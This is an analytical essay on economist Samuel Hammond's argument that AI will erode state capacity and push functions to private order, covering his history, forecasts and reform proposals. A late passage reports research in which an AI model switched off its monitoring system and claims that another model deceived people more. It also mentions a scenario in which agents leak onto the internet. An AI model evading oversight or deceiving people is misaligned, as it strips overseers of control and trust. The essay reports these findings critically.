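# Samuel Hammond on state capacity and government adoption of AI

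## Why Hammond thinks free government depends on technology

Samuel Hammond is an economist who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect governments. He is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington. The foundation's short biography, *Samuel Hammond* (2026), also lists earlier jobs as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another think tank.

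He first set out his argument about the state in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for his blog that the foundation republished. ("Leviathan" is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace.) His "Ninety-five theses on AI" followed in 2024. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) give the fullest academic version in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

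These texts share the premise that free government as the West knows it arose under particular technological conditions, and that new technology can take those conditions away. Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager and came to this view after changing his mind. He concluded that a world without governments would soon produce them again, because small jurisdictions would merge, conquer each other and sign treaties until they looked like states. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology interview, he said that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom are recent constructions, and that in some cases they came from states growing stronger.

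That makes state capacity central. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do, such as collect taxes, enforce laws and deliver services. Researchers often measure it by tax revenue as a share of national income, which ranges from close to 50 per cent in western and northern Europe to under 10 per cent in many sub-Saharan African countries.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond takes his account of liberty from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. They argue that liberty lasts only while the power of the state and the power of society roughly match. Society's power is its ability to organise, through voting, strikes, protests and associations. If the state becomes too powerful relative to society, it turns into a Despotic Leviathan, which can suppress freedom. If it falls too far behind, it becomes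 an Absent Leviathan, too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) later formalized this picture as a repeated contest between society and an elite that controls the state. Call the state's capacity *s* and society's capacity *x*, each between 0 and 1. Both decay unless the two sides keep investing. In each period the elite wins if *s* ≥ *x* + σ, where σ is a random shock that is most likely to be near zero. Extra capacity is worth having only if it might change the result, and the chance of that per unit added is *h*(*s* − *x*), where *h* is the probability density of σ. This chance is highest when the two sides are level. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead, and both then have less reason to invest because the stronger side will probably win anyway.

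The model's last assumption is that capacity is harder to build from a low base, as when a country has to train and station its first tax collectors. A side that drops below a certain threshold therefore tends to keep falling. This leads to three stable outcomes. In the first, which Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state, both capacities reach their maximum. In the second, a despotic state, society's capacity falls to zero and the state's settles below its maximum. The third is the reverse. Despotic states end up with less capacity than inclusive ones because nobody pushes them to build more.

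This is why staying in the corridor requires both powers to grow. Acemoglu and Robinson call the race the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll who runs to stay in place. New problems create demand for a more capable state, and a more capable state needs closer watching. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* describes the reverse, in which a state disappoints its citizens, they give it less money and power, and it then performs worse, confirming their doubts.

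Hammond illustrates the corridor with Switzerland and Afghanistan. Switzerland, whose 26 cantons have wide autonomy, is among the most decentralised countries, yet it ranks at or near the top of indices of freedom and human development. Afghanistan is also decentralised, but Hammond argues that clan loyalties and hills that shelter insurgents have kept a state from forming there, and that the Taliban met the demand for order. He concludes that weakening the state does not by itself make people freer.

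The comparison is fair as an illustration, though Hammond's explanation relies more on terrain and clans than his sources do. He admits that Switzerland also has mountains and had clans. Acemoglu and Robinson compare it with Montenegro, which shared both features but did not build a real state until the twentieth century, to show that these conditions do not determine the outcome. In their account, the Swiss began with a rudimentary state and the Montenegrins with none, and this modest difference was enough to send the two down different paths.

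In Project Syndicate's *Why Nation-Building Failed in Afghanistan*, Acemoglu himself blames the American approach to state-building. The intervention, including the fighting, cost some $2 trillion over 20 years. Its planners treated the lack of a state as an engineering problem that money and foreign expertise could solve. But most lasting states, Acemoglu argues, grew through compromise with the people they governed. Afghans saw this one as a foreign project to weaken their society, and its money went through a corrupt government in Kabul when it should have funded work with local groups. Afghanistan is therefore a difficult case for anyone who hopes to strengthen a state by equipping it better.

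### Why technology would change the state

Hammond adds a theory of what shifts the balance described by the corridor. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. Buying something from an outside contractor carries transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. A company does better to hire staff and give them orders when those costs are high, but it can buy more from outside as they fall.

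Hammond argues in the second *AI and Leviathan* essay that governments exist for similar reasons. A tax on pollution, for example, is far cheaper to run than a system of property rights in clean air, in which everyone affected would have to negotiate with every polluter. Roads and bridges involve too many competing interests for bottom-up bargaining. Governments also set common time zones and units of measurement so that people don't have to agree on them case by case.

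Competition then pushes governments towards a size and form that suit the costs of their time. A firm that does the wrong things in-house loses money and closes. Hammond concedes that the pressure on states is "weaker and more indirect", but bondholders punish wasteful states, and states that overreach can face revolt or break up, as the Soviet Union did. He thinks competition also produced the nation-state, as Europe's small principalities merged into larger units with armies and professional tax collectors because their neighbours were doing the same.

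Hammond argues that technology changes transaction costs, and so changes what kind of state can survive. Individual rights and impersonal law took hold only after printing and better records made possible strong central states that could enforce them. He therefore calls liberal democracy "the byproduct of a contingent technological equilibrium", and he thinks AI will almost certainly disturb it.

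Even if every step of the theory holds, it does not determine whether the state will grow or shrink. Easier monitoring favours a bigger state because a ministry can supervise more staff, while easier bargaining favours a smaller one because citizens can settle matters without a ministry. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI agents could handle the negotiation and enforcement that now make private deals over problems like pollution impractical. Hammond thinks regulators might write much more detailed rules, or their agencies might shrink as compliance becomes automatic. His forecast that liberal governments will lose ground on balance depends on further premises about legal limits on the state and how fast private firms adopt AI.

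He also goes further than Acemoglu and Robinson. They argue that liberty comes from people organising to constrain their rulers, and Acemoglu told MIT News, in *The permanent struggle for liberty*, that clever institutional design does not create it. They place Europe at the entrance to the corridor in 511, more than nine centuries before it had the printing press, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with the assemblies of Germanic tribes. When Hammond describes the same book in his interview, he starts with the wars of religion and the English Civil War.

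Their work supports a weaker claim than Hammond's, that AI might upset the balance in a free country, but not his view that technology made such a country free. In their model, a new military technology could suddenly raise state capacity, which could move a weak state into the corridor or a balanced one into despotism. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, makes the related point that small existing differences can have amplified effects on institutions during periods of disruption, and he counts present decisions about AI among his examples.

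### Evidence from the railways

To link monitoring costs to the size of the state, Hammond relies on *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2023), a study of the United States. He cited the working paper; a revised version (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) has since passed peer review at the *Review of Economic Studies*.

Records show that the federal government, excluding the Post Office, had 917 civilian employees in 1817 and 79,835 in 1905. Early in the nineteenth century, Washington could barely supervise distant officials. Inspectors typically visited each land office once a year, and one customs collector in New York took more than $1 million through bribes and embezzlement. Department heads appointed people they trusted, often friends or political allies, but the shortage of such people limited how far the government could spread. If faster travel made officials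 easier to check, Washington could hire strangers and open more offices.

To test this, Mastrorocco and Teso digitised 15,801 pages of staff lists and calculated the travel time between Washington and every county in each decade. Railways also bring economic growth, which attracts tax collectors, so they compared counties that had similar local track-building and similar gains in access to markets, but different changes in the journey to Washington. For example, neither Adams County nor Medina County in Ohio gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved almost equally. But in the 1840s alone, changes elsewhere in the network shortened the journey to Washington by 20 per cent from Medina and only 4 per cent from Adams.

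A fall of one standard deviation in (log) travel time to the capital raised the probability that a county had any federal employee by 10 percentage points, or about a third of the average. The estimates imply that 404 fewer counties would have had a federal presence in the early 1900s, a reduction of 24 per cent, if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level. Travel time to New York, Chicago and six other big cities had no such effect, which suggests that the effect came from the link to the capital.

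Other results suggest that monitoring was the reason. The effect was strong for managers and clerks, whose work is hard to check, and absent for manual and other non-clerical workers. It appeared in the tax bureaus but not in departments that mainly provided public goods. Where Washington was easier to reach, white-collar staff kept their jobs longer and fewer colleagues shared a surname, a rough sign of less family hiring.

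The telegraph evidence is weaker. In the working paper, Mastrorocco and Teso found similar patterns for 1845 to 1852, but they said they had limited means of ruling out that lines reached certain places first for other reasons. The main analysis in the later version is based on railways.

This is strong support for one step in Hammond's argument, in one country and one century. Most of the growth had other causes, and Mastrorocco and Teso include rising taxable wealth and demand for public services among them. Hammond also treats the result as an instance of legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a state can see and measure the society it governs, but the study is about Washington monitoring its own officials. A railway that lets the Treasury audit a customs house does not show it what citizens are doing, and the study does not measure whether citizens became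 more or less free.

### The printing press and the English Civil War

Hammond's main historical precedent for upheaval is the English Civil War of the 1640s. In the first *AI and Leviathan* essay, he argues that cheap print let religious dissenters find each other and organise against the Church, and made everyone more aware of neighbours who thought differently. Parliament was meanwhile contesting the Crown's authority. When legal controls on the press almost completely collapsed in 1643, radical groups multiplied, and within a few years the conflict ended in mass violence and the execution of the king. He sees the same pattern in the internet's effect on politics today and expects AI to intensify it.

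The timing is awkward for Hammond's theory because, as he acknowledges, the press came two centuries before the war. He answers that the important point is when printed output took off, which he places around the time of the war. That is plausible, since an invention matters little until people use it widely, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because over a long enough period of growth some crisis will always fall near the takeoff. Press controls collapsed after fighting had begun in 1642, so their collapse can help explain why the conflict grew more radical but not why it started.

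Hammond also grants that the war's immediate causes were "complex and manifold". A quarrel over whether king or Parliament held authority could have started without the printing press. The same technology also reached both the Swiss, who built an inclusive state, and the Prussians, who built a despotic one. In 1600, the Swiss cantons and Brandenburg, the core of later Prussia, both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, where European printing with movable type had begun.

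Bullock and colleagues add two more precedents. Industrialisation made mass movements easier to form and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. The internet helped protesters mobilise in the Arab Spring and may have fed populism in the West. These cases make it reasonable to expect that a technology as general as AI will change institutions too. But there are only three, including print, and all were chosen because upheaval followed. A fair test would also count inventions that spread widely without a constitutional crisis, perhaps including the telephone. The pace also varied: print took two centuries to reach Hammond's turning point, while the internet took a couple of decades.

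## How governments lose their functions if they do not adopt AI

Hammond expects AI to transform government much faster than print did, by about 2040. His account begins with the new powers that cheap AI gives ordinary people, some of which they can use against each other. In the first *AI and Leviathan* essay, he imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap, normal-looking glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. A wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch a cancer early. But privacy and security would collapse, because people built their homes and formed their habits when walls and clothing blocked others' view.

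Society could respond in three ways. People could change their norms and get used to nudity. They could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the state could ban the glasses, inspect people's eyewear and punish offenders. Hammond expects some mixture of these. He doesn't expect voluntary restraint to last, because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains by owning the glasses whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with them even if they would all prefer that nobody had them.

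The example is close to what AI can already do. Software can work out how bodies are positioned in a room from how they disturb Wi-Fi signals, and recognise people by their walk. Hammond thinks dangerous misuse will probably be rare, but rare problems can still lead to rules for everybody. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, for example, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. He expects more places to screen everyone who enters for the same reason.

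### Why private organisations would step in

Hammond thinks constitutional limits will hold the state back from providing this protection, though it is the obvious provider. He argues in the second essay that even if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, an American court could not make a defendant take the test, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from incriminating themselves. Most private organisations are not bound by the amendment. American law forbids employers to compel lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce that ban once a secret recording of an employee's face was enough to run the test.

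That last step needs more support. An employer who acts on secret tests has to buy the software and keep the results, and a well-equipped regulator could look for both. Private firms escape the rules in this example only if the regulator is too slow or too poorly equipped to catch them. The argument depends heavily on Hammond's other claim, that governments adopt technology slowly.

Hammond gave several examples of government's difficulty adapting in a June 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology. Federal rules for buying information technology reward compliance and avoiding risk. Most of the congressional offices he talks to regularly use ChatGPT against their own guidelines. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services struggled to share files because different parts of the department used different file systems. Managers can fix some of these problems, but drug trials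 go through three phases because the law requires them, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can adapt only as fast as Congress rewrites the law. Hammond added that companies that fail to adapt go out of business and others replace them, but there is only one federal government.

Hammond uses the airport as his model of what would fill the gap left by governments. In the third *AI and Leviathan* essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023, he describes airports as small surveillance states that people choose to enter. He thinks private companies have advantages in running such places. They owe visitors fewer rights than a government does, while competition, reputation and contracts give customers reasons to trust them. They can also refuse entry, which lets them design the whole place as one system. Gated communities could apply the same model where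 people live, with their own predictive policing and rapid AI arbitration of disputes.

Airports are an awkward example of private order because, as Hammond notes, public bodies own most American airports and federal officers screen the passengers at most of them. Airports show that people will accept strict checks in a place they have chosen to enter, but also that a government can run those checks. It is also easier for a traveller to take the bus than for a family to leave a company that provides its home, school and police.

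As private tutoring, medicine and arbitration become cheaper, Hammond expects people to abandon the public versions, and he thinks the effect will accumulate across many services. But a government does not lose revenue as soon as it loses users, since parents who pay for a private school still pay taxes. It would lose state capacity if people later stopped voting to fund services they no longer use, but Hammond does not show that they would.

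Hammond was still making this case in an interview on *ForeCast*, the podcast of the research organisation Forethought, released on 11 February 2026 with a full transcript. In the programme notes, Forethought writes that collapsing transaction costs could push towards "privatising the nation-state". On its newsletter page, it describes the same topic as "privatised alternatives to government functions". This is a much smaller claim, since private arbitrators could take over commercial disputes while the state kept its army and its power to tax. Both phrases are Forethought's summaries, not quotations from Hammond.

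The interview also covered whether states after AGI might look more like Dubai than Denmark. A listener's comment below the episode quotes the host asking about guest workers in the United Arab Emirates and Hammond answering that conditions there were better than in Qatar. This is a weak answer to a serious problem with private order. Competition between jurisdictions protects people who can afford to move, but guest workers often have neither that option nor a vote.

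### Ride-hailing as a precedent

Hammond thinks the whole process has already happened on a small scale with ride-hailing. Cities used to regulate their own taxis, the service was often poor, and only wealthy people could afford a private car with a driver. Then smartphones connected riders and drivers directly. Ratings largely replaced licences as a check on quality, and software set prices and planned routes. Taxi drivers resisted, sometimes violently, but passengers liked the new service enough that cities gave way.

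Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. He does not say which years. The pandemic of 2020 emptied the offices and airports that supplied many taxi passengers, so a fall measured over a period ending in 2021 would reflect much more than competition from apps. The figure is best treated as his rough estimate of a large fall.

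Hammond's conclusion that governance moved from a public commission to private platforms goes too far. New York's taxi commission also licenses the app companies' drivers. Hammond names robotaxis as the next step, but they too remain under public control. California, for example, requires companies to hold state permits before they carry passengers in driverless cars. Ride-hailing is good evidence that a private service can quickly overtake a regulated one, but the taxi commission survived and extended its regulation to the new service.

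### Overloaded courts and agencies

Governments can also lose functions when they can't keep up with the work. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests until it stops responding, except that nobody has to mean any harm. He told the Center for Humane Technology that if everyone has an AI lawyer, people could sue each other constantly, and courts would need AI judges in some form to cope. He expects similar trouble for the Internal Revenue Service, as AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs more complicated, and for Congress, where AI lobbyists would imitate the dialect of a member's constituents.

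This happens because AI saves people most of the hours or money they used to spend writing a legal claim, but an official still has to read and decide each one. The time and expense used to discourage many weak claims and some good ones.

In an invented example, an office can decide 110,000 cases a year and receives 100,000. If filings rise to 300,000 and each worker's output stays the same, the backlog grows by 190,000 cases a year. After three years, 570,000 cases are waiting, which is more than five years' work. Software that doubled each worker's output would raise capacity to 220,000, but the backlog would still grow by 80,000 a year. To keep up, each worker would have to decide about 2.7 times as many cases as before.

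A real office could also charge higher fees or penalise frivolous claims, and some people would stop filing once the wait became long enough. The backlog would then grow more slowly, but fees and delays would also turn away people with good claims. Hammond expects courts to sort disputes by type and push more civil and commercial cases into private arbitration, where AI judges would reach "provably neutral" decisions in an afternoon. He does not explain what would prove them neutral. The company that writes a contract often chooses the arbitrator too, which gives the arbitrator a reason to please it.

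Hammond gives no count of AI-written lawsuits, so he is guessing at how many the courts might receive. Simpler software has already helped flood a federal agency. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake, and that a single college student had filed more than 7 million. The commission still voted for repeal that December. Courts would find it harder to ignore a flood of lawsuits, because they have to rule on each case and hear appeals.

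### The scenario to the 2040s

The third essay gives dates for these developments. Hammond calls it "informed speculation" about what would happen if the American government changed little or not at all.

From 2024 to 2027, AI produces most of the content on the internet, and the news media and Hollywood turn against it. Companies use language models to automate paperwork and regulatory compliance, which has an effect like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. Several AI agents, programs that can act on their own, leak onto the internet and infect computers. Websites start to require proof that their users are human.

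In Hammond's scenario for 2028 to 2031, AGI arrives in about 2029, a date he bases on a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. AI systems learn office jobs by watching people do them, and many of those jobs disappear. The US government requires safety tests for the most powerful models, which prove easy to control.

Government falls seriously behind from 2032 to 2035. Regulators cannot track a booming economy, new medicines wait at the FDA while grey markets grow, and tax revenue declines as income shifts from wages to capital. Some countries with parliamentary ministries and high public trust reform their civil services. In the United States, the courts, the Senate and disputes with public-sector unions hold up the same reforms. By the late 2030s, families are leaving state schools in large numbers, neighbourhoods run their own drones and facial recognition, and the federal government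 has handed much of its administration to contractors.

In Hammond's scenario for the 2040s, cities reorganise as company towns with border checkpoints. He sorts countries into three kinds: police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies whose governments run on AI, with Estonia as the model. Strong states conquer failed ones. America would be a failed state without its scattered, partly self-governing communities, some of which flourish.

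The scenario ends in about 2045, when engineers in a free city in California finish training a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They know it is dangerous but want to switch it on anyway, and nobody is left who could stop them. Hammond cares about the order in which AI risks arrive because the earlier stages of AI, even if they kill nobody, could destroy the institutions that people would need to govern superintelligence.

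Hammond's warning assumes that governing a superintelligence would take a capable state, and it would hold even without the drones or the company towns. It also depends on a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. Hammond puts that gap at about sixteen years, because he expects shortages of data and computing power to slow progress, and in his scenario institutions decay during that time. If the gap were much shorter, today's institutions would face superintelligence before they had either decayed or reformed.

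### The early forecasts so far

Hammond's first period has a year left, but some of his predictions for it can already be checked. He was largely right that the news media and Hollywood would turn against AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025. But other publishers, including News Corp, sold OpenAI the right to use their articles.

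He also expected language models to fit easily into existing office routines, and his later examples give evidence for and against this. Congressional staff started using ChatGPT without waiting for permission, but a department whose staff struggle to share files will also struggle to give an AI system the records it needs. The prediction that most internet content would be synthetic is harder to assess, because Hammond does not say whether he means most of what is published or most of what people read.

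Hammond's assumption that the biggest models would be "eminently controllable" looks too confident. In 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that the most powerful language models had become much easier to control over two or three years. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, objected that a recent OpenAI model, o3, deceived people more than earlier ones. Hammond replied that such problems could be overcome and that basic limits on what a system can access would help a lot.

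An earlier experiment supports Raskin. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them discover that a monitoring system stood in the way. OpenAI's o1 switched the monitoring off, though only in a small share of runs and in an artificial setting. The result is still a problem for Hammond's reply in particular, because limits on access are of little use if the agent can change them.

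If AI were unreliable, governments would still face the pressures Hammond describes, and demand for protection would probably rise. But the private alternatives would be weaker, because the arbitrators, insurers and security companies in his account all need AI that works as intended. Customers would have less reason to leave a slow public court for a fast private one they could not trust.

### Whether slow adoption gives governments time

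The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main argument for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an impressive AI model has little effect on the economy until people build useful products from it and organisations change how they work. Both steps take time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around steam power. If companies adopt AI slowly too, the gap between them and the government will grow slowly, and officials will have time to catch up.

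Hammond accepts part of this. He said in the same 2025 interview that existing laws on healthcare, finance and education would slow the spread of AI more than any law on AI itself. But he thinks the delay will shrink as the technology improves. A company has to redesign its work around a narrow tool, whereas a general system could watch an employee and learn the job as it stands. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will remove the need for the kind of reorganisation that slowed the adoption of electricity.

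Figures from 2025 show individuals adopting AI faster than companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Yet in mid-2025, the US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* found that fewer than one in ten American firms used AI to produce goods or services. The survey counts a corner shop the same as a bank, so its result is a poor guide to how much of the economy those firms make up, and the figure is more than a year old.

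This supports Hammond's claim that courts and agencies could soon face a flood of filings, since a person can use AI to write a lawsuit or a tax appeal without reorganising anything. But the private courts, insurers and cities that could replace the state are organisations, and they would have to be built, financed and trusted first, which weakens his case. For some years, then, people might face slower public services with no good private alternative, an outcome Hammond largely leaves out of his scenario.

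## What Hammond wants governments to do with AI

Hammond wants governments to reform early enough to avoid that outcome. His second *AI and Leviathan* essay, on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, ends with three minimum steps. Governments should use AI tools in their own work. They should give up functions that AI makes obsolete, though he expects this to be painful. State and society should also agree on a new social contract, based on the old liberal idea that freedom depends on well-built institutions.

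He writes most about the first step. The best clues about the second are in his scenario for the 2030s, in which the federal road-safety regulator has little to do once most cars drive themselves, and private sensors and satellites displace much of the National Weather Service. But neither body is obviously obsolete, since somebody would still have to order recalls of faulty driving software, and a private forecaster has little reason to warn people who don't pay.

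In the third essay, Hammond promised a fourth about a good outcome in which leaders find a new balance between central and local power, but he does not seem to have published it. The links for TechFreedom's *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode in which he discussed the series, list only the first three parts. Readers have to piece his programme together from congressional testimony, the "Ninety-five theses" and the 2025 paper.

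### Reforms beneath the software

Hammond (2023) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* that government needed modernising "at the firmware-level". Firmware is the built-in software that a device's other programs depend on. His *Ninety-five theses on AI*, published the following year, calls for such reform in the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and agency structure.

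Any of the four can cancel the gain from a good tool. Suppose an agency uses AI to draft a regulation in a day. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must usually still publish the draft, give the public time to comment, and respond to the important points. Opponents can then sue. Civil service rules affect how soon the agency can hire engineers to run the AI system, and procurement rules affect whether it can buy one. If three agencies share responsibility for the problem, merging them will usually take an act of Congress.

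Hammond's most detailed proposal concerns procurement. A federal programme called FedRAMP checks the security of a cloud service once, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the check. He wants the most common AI services to go through the same kind of approval, which would let each agency's chief AI officer concentrate on custom-built systems. The government has since moved in this direction. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritising chatbots for routine use by federal workers.

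The other reforms depend more on legislation, and in his theses Hammond calls for Congress to be more productive than at any time since Franklin Roosevelt. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who answered the theses one by one in 2024, agreed that bureaucracies would have to change and thought Hammond was understating what was coming. But he did not believe Congress could keep up, and wanted it to get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react largely without it. His approach is more realistic about Congress, but it would give more power to the executive, which is awkward for anyone trying to keep the state in balance with society.

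### Federal rules on AI use

In the theses, Hammond also blamed the Biden administration for slowing agencies down. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the executive branch, told agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had until December to comply, obtain a waiver or stop using the AI. Hammond claimed that such layers of process raised "the risk of systemic government failure".

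He had been more guarded in his testimony a few months earlier, when he said that new AI governance boards might speed up adoption by coordinating it, or might waste their time "policing the phantom risks posed by basic machine learning". The second risk is real because so much ordinary software now contains some AI, and a broad rule could apply to a spam filter as well as a system that decides who gets benefits.

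Mowshowitz disagreed with the stronger claim. He accepted that slowing agencies for minor reasons adds some risk, but thought systemic failure would be inevitable without any such policies. He admitted this was not a strong area for him. Neither of them had much evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, so adoption grew quickly in the year the rules arrived. But a small trial counts the same as a system in daily use, and the figures can't show how fast adoption would have grown without the rules.

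In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's guidance on how federal agencies use AI. The new memo tells agencies to remove barriers to AI, but it keeps the chief AI officers, the governance boards and the public inventories. It still requires testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. Later that year, the government negotiated deals that gave agencies access to ChatGPT and some of its rivals for a dollar or less.

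Cheap access and friendlier rules were not enough to make adoption easy. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argued in January that agencies were still finding AI hard to adopt despite orders from the top. It partly blamed the administration's habit of presenting AI as a way to cut staff. If that is right, Biden's rules were not the main obstacle. Hammond's list of four reforms explains the difficulty better than his complaint about OMB, since an OMB memo cannot change the laws on hiring and procedure.

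### From single decisions to elections

Bullock and colleagues divide the possible uses of AI in government into three levels. The lowest is the single decision or task. Earlier research advised governments to let software act alone only where decisions were simple and repetitive. Bullock and colleagues think AGI would reverse this, with agencies giving most desk work to an AI agent by default. In their example, several agents share a policy analyst's job. One reads the licensing rules, another checks the case law and a third contacts outside parties for data. An official then approves or rejects their combined recommendation. People might still do work such as diplomacy and in-person welfare assessments.

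Their best example is tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers, and these audits fall especially heavily on Black single mothers. Part of the reason is that an automated system opens the cases and handles them by post. It concentrates on these returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules, unlike a wealthy person's partnerships and trusts. Bullock and colleagues suggest that more capable AI could ignore trivial discrepancies in the simple returns and make sense of the complicated ones.

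This is a good argument against crude automation, but a more capable system will help only if the IRS gives it a suitable goal. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn et al. (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their simulations suggested that choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would reduce the gap, whereas looking for wrongly claimed credits would tend to widen it. If the IRS used a better model to look for wrongly claimed credits, it could end up targeting the same people more accurately.

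The middle level is how an agency is organized. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to spread what researchers call system-level bureaucracy, in which software makes most decisions and few officials exercise judgment case by case. An agency could become one enormous AI system that copies itself whenever there is more work, or it could keep its familiar offices and chain of command, with an AI agent in each post. They warn that either form might leave very few people in control.

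The highest level is democratic input, or how citizens tell the government what to do. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could respond to consultations or even vote for them. They suggest that a twin that was right about its owner's interests in 99 per cent of cases might be a reasonable proxy when the owner lacked time or knowledge. But that accuracy would not guarantee a fair election. If 100 million twins each had a 1 per cent chance of error, random mistakes would largely cancel out, but a flaw they all shared could shift a million votes to the wrong side. Bullock and colleagues also worry about dignity, because people who delegate their political decisions may stop taking part in politics.

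### Estonia as a model

Hammond has admired Estonia for more than a decade. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), he recalls the first thing he wrote after moving to Washington in 2015 was an essay on how Uber and Estonia were preparing the way for "software to eat the state".

Since 2001, Estonian agencies have exchanged data through a system called X-Road. Each agency keeps its own records, and another agency's software can request a specific record through a secure connection. The requests follow a standard format, so a program can make them without an official retyping a form. The tax office can therefore fill in much of a person's return before the person sees it. Citizens also have a digital identity and can sign documents online with legal force.

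*AI and Leviathan* names the Estonian model without describing it, but this feature probably matters most to Hammond's argument. An AI agent acting for a citizen could call a government service in the same way, and the agency's software could answer. That would help with the overload he fears and with file-sharing problems like those at the Department of Health and Human Services.

The United States would find it difficult to copy Estonia's systems. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people and built them soon after independence, when it had few old systems to replace. The United States has many old systems, and its 50 state governments keep their own records. American privacy law also restricts how federal agencies match personal data, so some barriers that look like bad engineering are there to protect people.

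### Whether better tools are enough

A field trial in India shows that an accurate tool can fail to improve tax enforcement. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained a model on one state's tax returns to find bogus firms, which exist only on paper and help other businesses evade tax. Inspectors visited firms the model had flagged and confirmed that suspected fakes did not exist. The researchers kept a random group of suspicious firms off the inspection list for comparison. The inspections did not significantly increase the number of cancelled registrations or the amount of tax recovered.

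One reason, Bullock and colleagues note, is that the tax department had no clear process for tracking the flagged firms and acting on them. The trial is the best evidence for Hammond's view that procedure has to change along with software. It also suggests that his first minimum step may not be enough, because a government could adopt AI tools throughout its offices and gain very little state capacity.

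British results are more encouraging, but they mostly concern time saved. Justice Transcribe records and summarises probation officers' meetings with offenders, and the Ministry of Justice reported in 2025 that early pilots had roughly halved the time officers spent on notes. Any effect on public safety depends on how officers use that time.

Two other British trials, both run in late 2024, tested Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the larger one, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's smaller trial looked at the work itself. Users wrote summaries faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no good evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Models have improved so much since then that the spreadsheet result is probably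 out of date, but how the saved time gets used still depends on managers.

Hammond's own example is a more promising use of AI than general office work. He told Congress that about 30 lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission police competition across American health care and read tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could pick out the emails most likely to show misconduct for them to check. The same lawyers bring the cases, so they could spend the time saved on enforcement.

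### The Department of Government Efficiency

In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with Elon Musk as its leading figure. Hammond was hopeful about it, and in *DOGEmaxing*, published eight days after the inauguration, he wrote that his old strategy for disrupting bureaucracy seemed to be coming to fruition.

Hammond wanted to use software to improve core government services first, which would then make room for private platforms to take over other functions. He called the result an "Uber for governance". He preferred this to simply cutting the budget, arguing that starving a democratic government of money can make it grow. Borrowing makes public programmes feel cheap to voters, and agencies that work badly add spending and rules to compensate.

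DOGE put the cuts first. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, one of its engineers wrote an AI tool to choose contracts for cancellation. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool read only the first few pages of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) concluded that DOGE had saved little and produced few successful automations. The IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, including many of the specialists who audit complicated returns. This was close to the sabotage Hammond had said would backfire.

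Hammond was writing before most of this happened, so DOGE's record counts against his reading of Musk's project more than against the strategy. In 2023 he had told Congress that the aim should be to make the federal workforce more productive and free people for better uses, not to shrink it for its own sake. Brookings' account of how talk of job cuts made AI harder to adopt supports that advice.

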